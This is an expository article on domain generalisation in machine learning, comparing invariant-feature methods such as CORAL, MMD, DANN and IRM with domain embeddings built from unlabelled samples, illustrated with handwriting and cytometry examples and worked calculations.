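# Adapting to unseen domains with embeddings of a few unlabelled samples, compared with learning invariant features

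## The problem of predicting in a domain absent from training

Domain generalisation is the problem of training a machine-learning model on labelled data from several sources so that it predicts well on data from a source absent from the training data. In handwriting recognition, for example, a company collects characters from a few hundred people, labels each image with the character it shows, and trains a classifier on the whole collection. A new customer then uses the product. Compared with the training examples, this customer's letters lean the other way, the sevens have a bar through them, and the pen is thicker. The classifier has to recognise these characters without any labelled examples of the customer's handwriting.

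FEMNIST, a standard dataset for studying this problem, contains images of handwritten digits and upper- and lower-case letters in 62 classes, with each image identified by writer. In *Adaptive Risk Minimization*, Zhang, Marklund and colleagues (2020) trained a model on 262 writers, used 50 others to choose settings, and tested it on 35 more who were absent from the training data. Simon, Nicolas and colleagues (2026) note in *Few-shot Writer Adaptation via Multimodal In-Context Learning* that recognisers with good benchmark scores still frequently perform poorly on writers whose style is rare in the training data.

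The original motivation for this problem was medical. A flow cytometer measures physical and chemical properties of each cell in a blood sample. Before diagnosing leukaemia, a pathologist has to separate one type of cell from the rest, usually by drawing lines on a series of scatter plots. Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, wanted to automate this step. A laboratory has records of past patients whose cells an expert has labelled, but cells vary from patient to patient, and each new patient provides a full sample of unlabelled cells.

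### Domains and pooled training

A domain is a source of data with its own joint distribution $P(x, y)$ over inputs $x$ and labels $y$. The domains in the examples so far are writers and patients, but they can also be hospitals, countries or image styles. Papers also call a domain an "environment", "group" or "task". The boundaries between domains are partly a choice, which researchers usually make using whatever metadata the data set includes.

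Suppose there are $N$ training domains, and domain $i$ supplies $n_i$ labelled examples $(x_{ij}, y_{ij})$. The simplest thing to do is to put all the examples together and train one classifier on them, ignoring which domain each came from. This is pooled training. Papers call it ERM, for empirical risk minimisation, and it is the baseline that every other method has to beat. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, write its objective as an average over domains:

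$$\hat f_{\text{pool}} = \arg\min_{f} \; \frac{L_1(f) + \dots + L_N(f)}{N}, \qquad L_i(f) = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j} \ell\big(y_{ij},\, f(x_{ij})\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is a loss, which grows as the prediction gets worse. $L_i(f)$ is the average loss within domain $i$, and the objective averages $L_i(f)$ over the $N$ domains. Each writer therefore counts equally, however many characters they supplied. Weighting every example equally would instead give more weight to writers who supplied more characters. The two versions agree when all domains are the same size. In both, $f$ receives only $x$ as input.

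A low value of this objective means good performance on the training writers. The aim is good performance on the next one, and some assumption has to connect the two. The usual assumption is that sampling happens in two stages. Chance first picks a domain $D$ from some distribution $\mu$ over domains, and then picks examples from $D$. The quantity to minimise becomes the expected loss in a freshly picked domain:

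$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{D \sim \mu}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D}\big[\ell(y, f(x))\big]$$

Under two-stage sampling, a dataset with many examples can still be a small sample of domains. The FEMNIST training set in Zhang and colleagues' experiment has 62,732 images but only 262 draws from the distribution over writers. PACS, a popular image benchmark, has four domains: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. A model trained on three of them has a sample of three domains, which are hard to regard as random draws from any distribution.

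Researchers estimate $R(f)$ by holding out some of the domains they have. In leave-one-domain-out testing, they train on all domains but one, measure accuracy on the one left out, and repeat this for each domain. How reliable the estimate is depends on how closely the held-out domains resemble those the model will later be used on. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) point out in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that a method with no data from the test domain has to assume that some statistical regularity carries over from training, and that methods differ in which regularity they assume.

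The term "domain generalisation" has narrowed over time. Zhu and colleagues trace the problem to a 2011 paper by Gilles Blanchard, Gyemin Lee and Clayton Scott, in which the predictor took two arguments, the input and the distribution of inputs in the test domain. Most later work dropped the distribution, and recent surveys define the goal as a function of the input alone. Zhu and colleagues attribute the change largely to the data sets. Image benchmarks came to dominate the field, and in many of them a single classifier suits every domain, since a sketch and a photograph of a dog should both be labelled "dog". The term can therefore mean any prediction in a domain absent from training or, more narrowly, such prediction without using any test data beyond the current input.

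### Three ways in which a new domain can differ

Any joint distribution can be factored as $P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$ or as $P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$. The standard classification of shifts is based on which factor changes and which stays fixed.

Under **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs $P(x)$ changes, while the probability of each label given an input, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same. Scott (2018), in *A Generalized Neyman-Pearson Criterion for Optimal Domain Adaptation*, gives the example of a disease classifier trained on volunteers in a clinical study and then used on the general public. Suppose that 60% of the volunteers have a cough and only 20% of the public do. In both groups, 10% of people with a cough have the disease, and 1% of people without one. The disease is more common among the volunteers (6.4% against 2.8%), but the right prediction for a coughing patient is 10% in both groups.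 A model that has learned the two conditional probabilities therefore needs no adjustment. In practice, covariate shift can still cause errors, because a model learns $P(y \mid x)$ well only where it has seen many inputs.

**Label shift.** The frequencies of the labels $P(y)$ change, while the inputs that go with each label, $P(x \mid y)$, stay the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia predictor whose training patients have the disease at a rate of 0.1%. In January the same predictor suddenly flags 5% of patients. Take 5% to be the true January rate, and suppose that in every season 80% of pneumonia patients cough and 10% of everyone else does. At the training rate, a coughing patient has pneumonia with probability

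$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.8}{0.001 \times 0.8 + 0.999 \times 0.1} \approx 0.8\%.$$

In January the same calculation with 0.05 and 0.95 gives about 30%. The disease causes coughs as often as before, but the probability that someone with a cough has the disease is now quite different.

In **posterior drift**, the probability of a label given the same input changes between domains. This is common when labels record someone's judgement. Zhu and colleagues cite a sentence from a data set on attitudes to age, "Old people's appearance contains so much lived life", which two of five annotators marked as very positive, two as somewhat positive and one as very negative. In a numerical example, two reviewers might write "does the job" equally often, but the first gives four stars with it 80% of the time and the second 30% of the time, and both give three stars otherwise. A classifier trained on their pooled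 reviews would always predict four stars and be right 55% of the time. A classifier that was also given the reviewer's identity would predict four for the first and three for the second, and be right 75% of the time.

These categories overlap, as the pneumonia example already suggests. Scott shows why with Bayes' rule. Let $\pi$ be the frequency of label 1 in a domain, and let $p_1(x)$ and $p_0(x)$ be the densities of the inputs that carry label 1 and label 0. Then

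$$P(y = 1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\dfrac{p_0(x)}{p_1(x)}}$$

Since $\pi$ appears on the right, changing the label frequencies changes the probability of a label given an input, unless only one label ever produces that input. For example, if $p_0(x)$ is zero, the probability is 1 for any $\pi$. Label shift therefore matters most where the classes are hard to tell apart.

How much the change matters also depends on how the classifier is scored. In the pneumonia example, the probability of pneumonia rises about 37-fold, but "no pneumonia" remains the more likely answer, so a classifier scored only on accuracy should predict the same thing in both periods. In the reviewer example, the best answer flips. Zhu and colleagues reserve the term "posterior drift" for problems like the reviewer example, in which the best classifier varies substantially between domains.

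*Transfer Learning for Classification under Decision Rule Drift* (Wang and Ning, 2025) uses a definition of posterior drift that is stricter in a different respect: $P(y \mid x)$ changes while $P(x)$ stays the same. Scott's definition also holds $P(x)$ fixed. If two domains have identical input distributions, a model cannot identify its domain from any number of unlabelled samples. Methods that learn about a domain from its unlabelled inputs therefore need the broader kind of drift that Blanchard and colleagues allow for, in which $P(x)$ and $P(y \mid x)$ change together.

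A new writer can be classified under more than one type of shift. Letter frequencies in English stay much the same from writer to writer, but the shape of each letter, $P(x \mid y)$, changes. Xiao and Snoek (2024), in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, list this separately as "conditional shift", and use "concept shift" for what others call posterior drift. A new writer introduces only covariate shift if every shape has one correct reading regardless of who drew it, but also posterior drift if one person's "2" is another person's "a".

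### What each method may see, and when

Methods for handling a new domain differ in how much data from that domain they have access to, so comparing two of them means little unless it is clear which data each one had.

| Setting | Data from the test domain | When the model receives it | Do weights change to suit the test domain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain generalisation (narrow sense) | Only the input to classify | At prediction | No |
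| Unsupervised domain adaptation | Unlabelled inputs | During training | Yes, as part of training |
| Source-free adaptation | The whole unlabelled test set | After training, before prediction | Usually |
| Test-time adaptation | Unlabelled inputs, singly or in batches | During prediction | In some methods |
| Domain embedding | A few unlabelled inputs | After training | No |

All five settings use labelled training data, and none allows labels from the test domain. Semi-supervised domain adaptation, a category listed in *Domain Generalization for Time Series* (2026), is an easier problem because it adds a few labelled examples from the test domain.

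In practice, unsupervised domain adaptation differs from the other approaches because somebody has to obtain the new writer's pages before training starts. *Zero-Shot Synthetic-to-Real Handwritten Text Recognition via Task Analogies* (2026) notes that handwriting researchers call this "writer adaptation", and contrasts it with domain generalisation, where no target data is available. Zhang and colleagues observe that most adaptation methods of this kind also assume a single test domain. A product with thousands of new customers would therefore need something like a training run for each.

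In test-time adaptation, a model first sees data from the new domain when it is used. Xiao and Snoek define the term broadly, to include both methods that update the model's weights and methods that leave the weights unchanged and alter the input or the prompt instead. Simon and colleagues point out that updating weights requires extra computation and careful tuning.

Under this broad definition, a domain embedding is one form of test-time adaptation. A network turns a few unlabelled samples from the new domain into a vector, and the classifier receives that vector along with each input. Unlike in many other forms, the classifier has already been trained with such vectors. Dubey, Ramanathan and colleagues (2021) stress in *Adaptive Methods for Real-World Domain Generalization* that their version uses no data from the test domain during training and does no retraining afterwards.

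Dubey and colleagues also call the need for unlabelled samples "trivial", because the test set itself can supply them. That is reasonable for cytometry, where each sample contains many cells, and for handwriting, where people write sentences and paragraphs, but less so for the first character a new customer writes or for a clinic that sends a single scan. Zhang and colleagues address this case by letting test inputs arrive one at a time, so that the model accumulates information about the domain with each input.

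The rules in the table apply to a model's weights and to its settings, such as the learning rate, the length of training and the strength of any penalty. Choosing these settings by accuracy on the test domain indirectly uses test labels. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a domain generalisation method is incomplete unless it includes a way to choose them without those labels.

### Two responses

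One way to handle an unseen domain is to remove information about domains. Invariant-feature methods train a network whose features, or the predictor on top of them, behave the same way in every training domain, in the hope that this will carry over to new ones. The model needs no preparation at test time, so it can immediately classify a single input from a new domain. These methods assume that one relationship between features and labels holds in every domain.

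The other response is to measure the domain and use it. Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization*, give the example of a classifier that diagnoses disease from magnetic resonance images. Scanners of different brands produce somewhat different images, so the classifier should work slightly differently for each, and it makes sense to tell it which brand it is dealing with. For a domain absent from training no such label may exist, and a summary $m$ of the domain has to stand in for it. Zhu and colleagues write the resulting objective next to the pooled one, and the only difference is an extra argument:

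$$\hat f_{\text{DI}} = \arg\min_{f} \; \frac{L_1(f) + \dots + L_N(f)}{N}, \qquad L_i(f) = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j} \ell\big(y_{ij},\, f(x_{ij}, m_i)\big)$$

The summary can be a written description of the domain or, as with a domain embedding, a vector that a network computes from unlabelled samples. The argument for using a summary is that the classifier with the lowest average loss across domains may be far from the best one for any particular domain. Dubey and colleagues call this distance the "adaptivity gap". Computing the summary from unlabelled samples assumes that a domain's inputs reveal something about how its labels relate to them. Blanchard and colleagues describe their approach as a complement to methods that match features across domains, and Dubey and colleagues also expect the two to combine easily.

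## How invariant-feature methods remove domain information

An invariant-feature method starts from pooled training and adds a penalty for differences between the training domains. Split the classifier $f$ into two parts: a network $h$ that turns an input into a vector of features, $z = h(x)$, and a smaller classifier $w$ that turns the features into a prediction. Training then minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_i(w \circ h) \;+\; \lambda\,\Omega$$

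where $\Omega$ is the penalty and $\lambda$ is its weight. With $\lambda = 0$ this is pooled training. The label loss has to stay in the objective because the penalty alone is too easy to satisfy. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, point out that a network could send every input to a single point, which makes all domains look identical and leaves nothing to classify.

Many of these penalties come from unsupervised domain adaptation, where $\Omega$ compares a labelled training domain with an unlabelled test domain. Domain generalisation in the narrow sense has no test data, so $\Omega$ compares the training domains with each other. In the handwriting example, the penalty pushes $h$ towards features that are the same for every writer, for instance by removing slant.

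### CORAL and MMD

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, compares feature covariances. A covariance matrix records how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. If $C_i$ and $C_j$ are the covariance matrices of $d$ features in two domains, the loss is

$$\ell_{\text{CORAL}} = \frac{1}{4d^2}\,\lVert C_i - C_j \rVert_F^2$$

The double bars denote the sum of the squared differences between the two matrices' corresponding entries. At each training step, the same network processes a batch from each domain, and the gradient of this loss is added to the gradient of the label loss. With more than two training domains, the penalty is averaged over pairs of domains. Sun and Saenko chose $\lambda$ so that the two losses were about equal by the end of training. When they set $\lambda$ to zero in one experiment, the distance between the covariances grew to at least 100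 times what it was with the penalty, so training on labels alone can make the domains' features more different.

CORAL does not align the domains' means, because computing a covariance subtracts each domain's mean first. If a feature has a mean of 0 in one domain and 5 in another, with the same variance in both, the CORAL loss is zero.

MMD, or maximum mean discrepancy, does compare averages, but only after mapping each feature vector into a larger space. Let $\phi$ be the map and $k(z, z') = \langle\phi(z), \phi(z')\rangle$ the corresponding kernel, a measure of similarity between two feature vectors. The average $\mu_i = \mathbb{E}[\phi(z)]$ over domain $i$ is its kernel mean embedding, and the penalty is the squared distance between two embeddings:

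$$\lVert \mu_i - \mu_j \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(z_i, z_i') + \mathbb{E}\,k(z_j, z_j') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(z_i, z_j)$$

This adds the average similarity within each domain and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. The kernel determines which differences between the domains MMD measures. If $k$ is the dot product, $\phi$ leaves the features unchanged and MMD compares their ordinary means. Sun and Saenko describe CORAL as similar to MMD with a polynomial kernel. Some kernels, including the Gaussian, are "characteristic". *Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Representations* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2018) explains that with such a kernel, the embedding preserves all the information about a distribution. The penalty is then zero only if the features have exactly the same distribution in both domains.

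A kernel mean embedding is a vector that summarises a domain, much like a domain embedding. MMD training removes the differences between these vectors across domains, whereas a domain-embedding method gives such vectors to the classifier as input.

### DANN and its class-conditional version

In a domain-adversarial neural network, or DANN, a second classifier takes the place of the fixed formula. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, attach a domain classifier $q$ to the features and train it to predict which domain each input came from. The full objective is

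$$\min_{h,\,w}\;\max_{q}\;\; L_{\text{label}}(w \circ h) - \lambda\, L_{\text{domain}}(q \circ h)$$

At each step, $w$ changes to lower the label loss and $q$ changes to lower the domain loss. The feature network $h$ changes to lower the label loss and *raise* the domain loss. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) describes how to make all three updates in one ordinary backward pass, using a "gradient reversal layer" between $h$ and $q$. This layer passes the features on unchanged but multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ on the way back. The original method has two domains. With $N$ domains, the domain classifier needs $N$ outputs, as in *Multi-layer Domain Adaptation for Deep Convolutional Networks* (2019).

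The domain classifier $q$ can always predict from the domain sizes alone, without using the features. If the best possible $q$ does no better than that, the features carry no information about the domain, and their distribution $P(z)$ is the same in every domain. Ganin and colleagues convert the error rate $\epsilon$ of a domain classifier into a distance, $2(1 - 2\epsilon)$. For two domains of equal size, this distance is 0 when the classifier performs at chance and 2 when it is always right.

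The justification for DANN is a bound that Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2006. Ignoring terms that shrink with more data, the error in a test domain is at most the sum of the error in the training domain, the distance between the two input distributions, measured by how well a domain classifier can tell them apart, and a term $\beta$. This term is at least the lowest combined error that any single classifier can reach on the two domains. DANN is trained to reduce the first two terms. The argument is weaker in domain generalisation, because the bound depends on the distance to the new domain and training can only reduce distances between training domains.

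The class-conditional version also gives the domain classifier the label, so it predicts the domain from $(z, y)$. If most of the sevens come from one writer, the classifier can predict that writer from the label alone, whatever the features are. $h$ can only remove the domain information that remains once the label is known. In the notation of *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026), the goal is $I(Z; D \mid Y) = 0$, which holds exactly when $P(z \mid y)$ is the same in every domain. This is straightforward in domain generalisation, where every training domain has labels. Domain adaptation has no test labels, so methods such as the conditional domain adversarial network (CDAN) have to use predicted ones.

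### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) does not compare feature distributions at all. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, instead require that one classifier on top of the features be the best possible in every training domain:

$$\min_{h,\,w}\; \sum_{i} L_i(w \circ h) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} L_i(\bar w \circ h)\;\text{ for every } i$$

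For squared error and cross-entropy, this means that the expected label given a feature value, $\mathbb{E}[y \mid z]$, is the same in every domain where that value occurs. The value can still be common in one domain and rare in another.

Their main example has two inputs, one a cause of the label and the other an effect. The cause $x_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$. The label is $y = x_1$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the effect is $x_2 = y$ plus noise of variance 1. The two training domains have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. The best prediction from $x_1$ alone is $\hat y = x_1$ in both, with a mean squared error of 10 in the first and 20 in the second. The best prediction from $x_2$ alone is $0.952\,x_2$ in the first and $0.976\,x_2$ in the second, with an error below 1 in both. Pooled training will therefore rely heavily on $x_2$. If a new domain sets $x_2$ to a million for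 every example, $x_2$ no longer depends on $y$, and the prediction from $x_2$ is off by nearly a million, while $\hat y = x_1$ works as before.

CORAL, MMD and DANN would all be unsuitable here because they penalize differences in distribution between domains. The variance of $x_1$ is 10 in one domain and 20 in the other, so the penalty discourages the model from using $x_1$, the only input that is safe to use. Arjovsky and colleagues call this the "wrong type of invariance".

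The constraint in IRM is expensive, since checking it means solving a separate optimisation problem for each domain. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces it with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi}\; \sum_{i} L_i(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\lVert \nabla_{w \mid w = 1}\, L_i(w \cdot \Phi)\big\rVert^2$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole predictor and $w$ is a number fixed at 1. The gradient measures whether multiplying every prediction in domain $i$ by slightly more or less than 1 would reduce the loss. The compromise predictor $\Phi = 0.96\,x_2$ has a gradient of about 0.3 in the first domain and −1.2 in the second, so smaller predictions would reduce the loss in the first and larger ones would reduce it in the second. For $\Phi = x_1$ the gradient is zero in both. A large enough $\lambda$ therefore favours $x_1$ over $0.96\,x_2$, even though $x_1$ has a much higher training error. A predictor that always outputs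 zero also has no penalty, and again only the label loss rules it out.

### Reasons to remove domain information

Invariant-feature methods are appealing in practice because training produces one fixed function, which needs no samples from a new domain and always gives the same prediction for the same input.

The other reason to remove domain information is to protect against cues whose relation to the label reverses in a new domain. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine a classifier for cows and camels. In one country 80% of the cow pictures show green pasture, and in another 90% do. A classifier trained on the pooled pictures can learn that green means cow, and then fail on a cow on a beach. If only 10% of cows in a new domain stand on grass, a classifier that relies only on the background will recognise only those 10%. The difference between 80% and 90% is evidence that the background is unreliable,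 and pooling the data discards it. If the figure had been 90% in both countries, an invariant-feature method would have had no evidence against the background either.

*Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) argues that a model should ideally drop all domain-specific variation and keep only the core meaning of an image. Its method aligns image features with text descriptions of each class, on the reasoning that whatever an image does not share with the text is probably style.

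### The cost when label frequencies differ

Suppose that 80% of examples are positive in domain A and 20% in domain B, and that the inputs are clear enough for a good classifier to label all of them correctly. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, then any classifier that sees only the features must predict "positive" equally often in both, at some rate $p$. In A, the predicted and actual rates differ by $|0.8 - p|$, and at least that share of the predictions must be wrong. The same goes for $|p - 0.2|$ in B. Hence

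$$e_A + e_B \;\ge\; |0.8 - p| + |p - 0.2| \;\ge\; 0.6$$

With $p = 0.5$, each domain has an error rate of at least 30%. With $p = 0.8$, domain A can have no errors, but domain B has an error rate of at least 60%. If the domains are the same size, average accuracy cannot exceed 70%, even though pooled training could in principle reach 100%.

Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved the general result in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. If a predictor gives positive answers at the same rate in two groups, its error rates in the two groups sum to at least the difference between the groups' actual positive rates, so at least one group's error rate is half that difference or more. They were studying fairness, where the groups were people of different race or gender and the aim was equal rates of positive predictions. The proof uses nothing specific to people, so it applies unchanged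 to domains. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) restates the bound of half the difference for learned features.

Training rarely aligns features perfectly in practice. Zhao and Gordon note that a domain classifier of limited capacity can enforce only approximate alignment, which weakens the trade-off but does not remove it. By the same arithmetic, if the predicted rates are 60% in A and 40% in B, the errors in the two domains must sum to at least 0.4.

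Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a related bound using a different distance between distributions. Their bound is looser, giving only about 0.14 for the 80/20 case. They also show that alignment can fail even when label frequencies are equal. In their example, inputs in domain A are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and are positive above −½. Inputs in B are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and are positive below 1½. Predicting "positive" between −½ and 1½ is right every time. If $h$ adds 1 to the inputs from A and subtracts 1 from those from B, both domains are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the alignment is perfect. But the positives are now the upper half in A and the lower half in B, so every prediction is right in one domain and wrong in the other, and the two error rates always sum to 1. In terms of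 the Ben-David bound, aligning the features reduced the distance to zero but raised the lowest achievable combined error from 0 to 1.

Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN to transfer between three sets of digit images (MNIST, USPS and SVHN) whose label frequencies differ. Accuracy on the test domain rose for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while training accuracy kept improving. This fits the theory, but the digits in these sets also look very different, so label frequencies may not fully explain the decline. They report similar declines on data that they unbalanced artificially. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods of this kind are "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ.

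Matching feature distributions within each class avoids the bound. Suppose a classifier behaves the same way within each class in both domains, correctly labelling 90% of positives and mislabelling 10% of negatives. It still predicts "positive" 74% of the time in A and 26% in B, because positives make up 80% of A and 20% of B. Its error rate is 10% in each domain, so the two errors sum to 0.2.

Li, Gong and colleagues built a method on this idea that penalises, for each class, the spread of the domains' kernel mean embeddings around their average. This penalty is easy to overfit because a class may have few examples in a given domain, so they add a second penalty that compares whole domains after weighting every class equally. With this weighting, the 80/20 and 20/80 domains both count as 50/50.

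Even when $P(z \mid y)$ is fixed, $P(y \mid z)$ can change if label frequencies change. In the example, a positive prediction is correct 97% of the time in A (0.72 out of 0.74) but only 69% in B (0.18 out of 0.26). Li, Gong and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect the effect to be small when the features predict the label well.

IRM requires the 97% and the 69% to be equal, which they are not here. Zhao and Gordon cite a theorem by Alexandra Chouldechova showing that when label frequencies differ across domains, no imperfect yes-or-no classifier can keep both its error rates within each class and the reliability of each prediction the same across those domains. Conditional DANN and IRM therefore have incompatible aims on such data, unless the features determine the label.

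A simple way to compare the methods is to ask whether each would accept an ideal feature, one that equals the label.

| Method | What it holds constant across training domains | Does it accept a feature equal to the label when label frequencies differ? |
|---|---|---|
| CORAL | Covariance of the features | Only if the variances happen to agree |
| MMD, characteristic kernel | Distribution of the features, $P(z)$ | No |
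| DANN | Distribution of the features, $P(z)$ | No |
| Conditional DANN | Distribution of the features within each class, $P(z \mid y)$ | Yes |
| IRM | Best classifier on the features, $\mathbb{E}[y \mid z]$ | Yes |

In the 80/20 case, CORAL does not penalise a feature equal to the label, because the feature's variance happens to be $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$ in both domains. If 80% of examples were positive in one domain and 50% in the other, the variances would be 0.16 and 0.25, and CORAL would penalise the feature.

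### Keeping domain-specific information as well

The label-shift bound is one case of a wider trade-off between accuracy and invariance. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (2020) derives which combinations of the two a representation can achieve, exactly for regression and partly for classification. Several papers from 2026 argue that full invariance gives up too much accuracy.

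Nguyen and colleagues studied the effect of adding domains. Under exact class-conditional invariance, each additional domain adds constraints on the features, so the information that the best features carry about the label can only stay the same or fall. Test accuracy may not fall too, since some of the lost information may be misleading. They therefore trained CORAL on rotated and coloured digits, increasing the number of domains while keeping the total amount of data fixed. Accuracy first rose and then fell. The fall from the peak was 2.6 points at the lowest penalty weight and 7.9 at the highest, which suggests that the penalty caused much of it.

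Their alternative is to align only some domains with each other. Six small networks, or "experts", sit on top of a shared one, and a router sets how much each expert contributes for a given input. Each expert aligns only the classes and domains it mostly handles. On PACS, this architecture scored 89.1% without alignment, 87.1% when aligning all domains, and 90.9% with the full selective method. The full method includes two extra terms that make the router choose clearly between experts and use them evenly overall. Without those terms, selective alignment scored 89.0%, which avoided the loss from aligning all domains but did not improve on using no alignment.

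In *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026) study the outlining of organs and tumours in three-dimensional scans. Their invariant features come from a frozen network trained on synthetic images, which gives similar outputs whatever the scanner. They compared a model that received only these features with one that also received the raw scan. Adding the scan lowered validation scores on three of six datasets, because the model learned to rely on raw intensities. They then randomly hid a share of the input channels during training, so the model could not depend on any one of them. With the best share for each dataset, the combined model beat invariant features alone on all six, by 0.5 to 5.9 points of Dice score, a measure of overlap from 0 to 100. On test data from new domains, it had the best average rank of the ten methods compared.

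They also prove that invariant features limit performance. In every domain, the best predictor that uses both sources beats the best one that uses invariant features alone. This follows almost directly from their assumption that the raw scan always adds some information about the label. However, the best predictor may differ from domain to domain, and the theorem does not guarantee that any single fixed predictor beats the invariant one everywhere. Achieving the full gain may therefore require information about the current domain.

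Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Should Bias be Eliminated?*, get that information from unlabelled test inputs. They split an image's features into content $c$, such as the shape of the animal, and domain-specific features $b$, such as the background. If the animal is hard to make out, a desert background is a reasonable hint that it is a camel. Assuming that $c$ and $b$ are independent given the label, the log-odds of a positive label split into two parts:

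$$\log\frac{P(y{=}1 \mid c, b)}{P(y{=}0 \mid c, b)} = \log\frac{P(y{=}1 \mid b)}{P(y{=}0 \mid b)} + \log\frac{P(y{=}1 \mid c)\,/\,P(y{=}1)}{P(y{=}0 \mid c)\,/\,P(y{=}0)}$$

The second part equals $\log P(c \mid y{=}1) - \log P(c \mid y{=}0)$, so it does not change when label frequencies do. In the earlier example with 90% and 10%, a positive prediction multiplies the odds by 9 in both domains, but it is correct 97% of the time in one and 69% in the other. The first part does change between domains, so at test time the method labels the new inputs using content alone, retrains the background predictor on those labels, and corrects the retrained predictor's output for the labels' expected error rates.

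The new method averaged 83.4% accuracy on PACS, against 78.0% for pooled training and 81.5% for the best competing method. It led the best competitor by only 0.3 points on Office-Home and 0.2 on DomainNet, which are both larger benchmarks. The fairest comparison is with Stable Feature Boosting, an earlier method that also adapts on unlabelled test inputs but assumes fixed label frequencies. The new method beat it by 2.2 points on PACS, 2.4 on Office-Home and 1.3 on DomainNet.

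## How a domain embedding is built and used

*Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2011) writes the classifier as a function $f(P, x)$, where $x$ is an input and $P$ is the distribution of inputs in its domain. In the cytometry example, $x$ is one cell and $P$ is the distribution of all the patient's cells. The pathologist also looks at this distribution before labelling any cell, so the classifier has the same information as the pathologist.

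In practice the predictor gets a sample from $P$, not $P$ itself. Each labelled cell $x_{ij}$ of training patient $i$ becomes a pair $(\hat P_i, x_{ij})$, where $\hat P_i$ is the patient's full set of cells, so all pairs from one patient share a first element. To learn from these pairs, an algorithm needs a way to represent sets of cells so that it can compare them.

### Kernel mean embeddings

The kernel mean embedding that MMD compares between domains serves this purpose. It is the average of a feature map $\phi$ over a domain's inputs, which an algorithm estimates from a sample:

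$$\mu_P = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[\phi(x)] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \phi(x_j)$$

Muandet, Fukumizu and colleagues (2016) note in *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* that the sample average on the right is an unbiased estimate of the true embedding and converges to it as $n$ grows. The embedding is also easier to estimate than the distribution itself.

How much information the average retains depends on $\phi$. Take three domains whose inputs are single numbers. Inputs are −1 or 1 with equal probability in domain A, and −2 or 2 with equal probability in B. In C, they are 0 three quarters of the time, and otherwise −2 or 2 with equal probability. If $\phi(x) = x$, the embedding is the ordinary mean, which is 0 in all three. Adding $x^2$ as a second feature separates B, where its average is 4, from A and C, where it is 1. A further feature such as $x^4$ separates A, where its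 average is 1, from C, where it is 4.

A Gaussian kernel corresponds to an infinite list of features, so a domain's embedding is easiest to picture as a curve. The height of the curve at a point $t$ is the average similarity between $t$ and the domain's inputs, so the curve looks like a smoothed histogram. If the similarity between an input $x$ and $t$ is $e^{-(x-t)^2/2}$, the height at $t = 0$ is 0.61 for domain A and 0.78 for domain C.

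Blanchard, Lee and Scott used these embeddings in a support vector machine, which scores a new input by a weighted vote of the training examples. With labels of $1$ and $-1$, the score is

$$f(P, x) = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, y_{ij}\; k_P(P_i, P)\; k_X(x_{ij}, x), \qquad k_P(P_i, P) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \mu_{P_i} - \mu_P \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

$k_X$ measures how similar two cells are, and $k_P$ measures how similar two patients' clouds of cells are. Training sets the weights $\alpha_{ij}$, most of them to zero. The distance between two patients' embeddings determines how much one patient's cells count in predictions for the other.

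Suppose a new patient's cell is equally similar to a lymphocyte from patient 1 and to a cell of another type from patient 2, and the two training cells have equal weights. If the new patient's cloud has a similarity of 0.9 to patient 1's and 0.3 to patient 2's, the lymphocyte's vote is larger and the new cell is classified as a lymphocyte. Pooled training is the special case in which $k_P$ is always 1, so the two votes would tie. Some multi-task methods set $k_P$ to 1 within a patient and to a smaller constant $\tau$ between patients. For a new patient, every vote is then multiplied by $\tau$, so the new patient's cloud does not affect the prediction.

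A simpler choice for $k_P$, the dot product of the two embeddings, would make the score linear in $P$. If half of a patient's cells came from one distribution and half from another, the score for any given cell would have to be the average of its scores under the two. The exponential removes this restriction.

The method becomes slow as the data grow. In the longer version of the paper, Blanchard and colleagues show that the dot product of two sample embeddings is the average of all pairwise similarities between the two samples. For two patients with 1,000 cells each, this means averaging a million similarities. Training time for a standard solver grows with at least the square of the total number of examples, so they developed a faster approximation that uses a finite list of random features.

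### Learning the summary with a neural network

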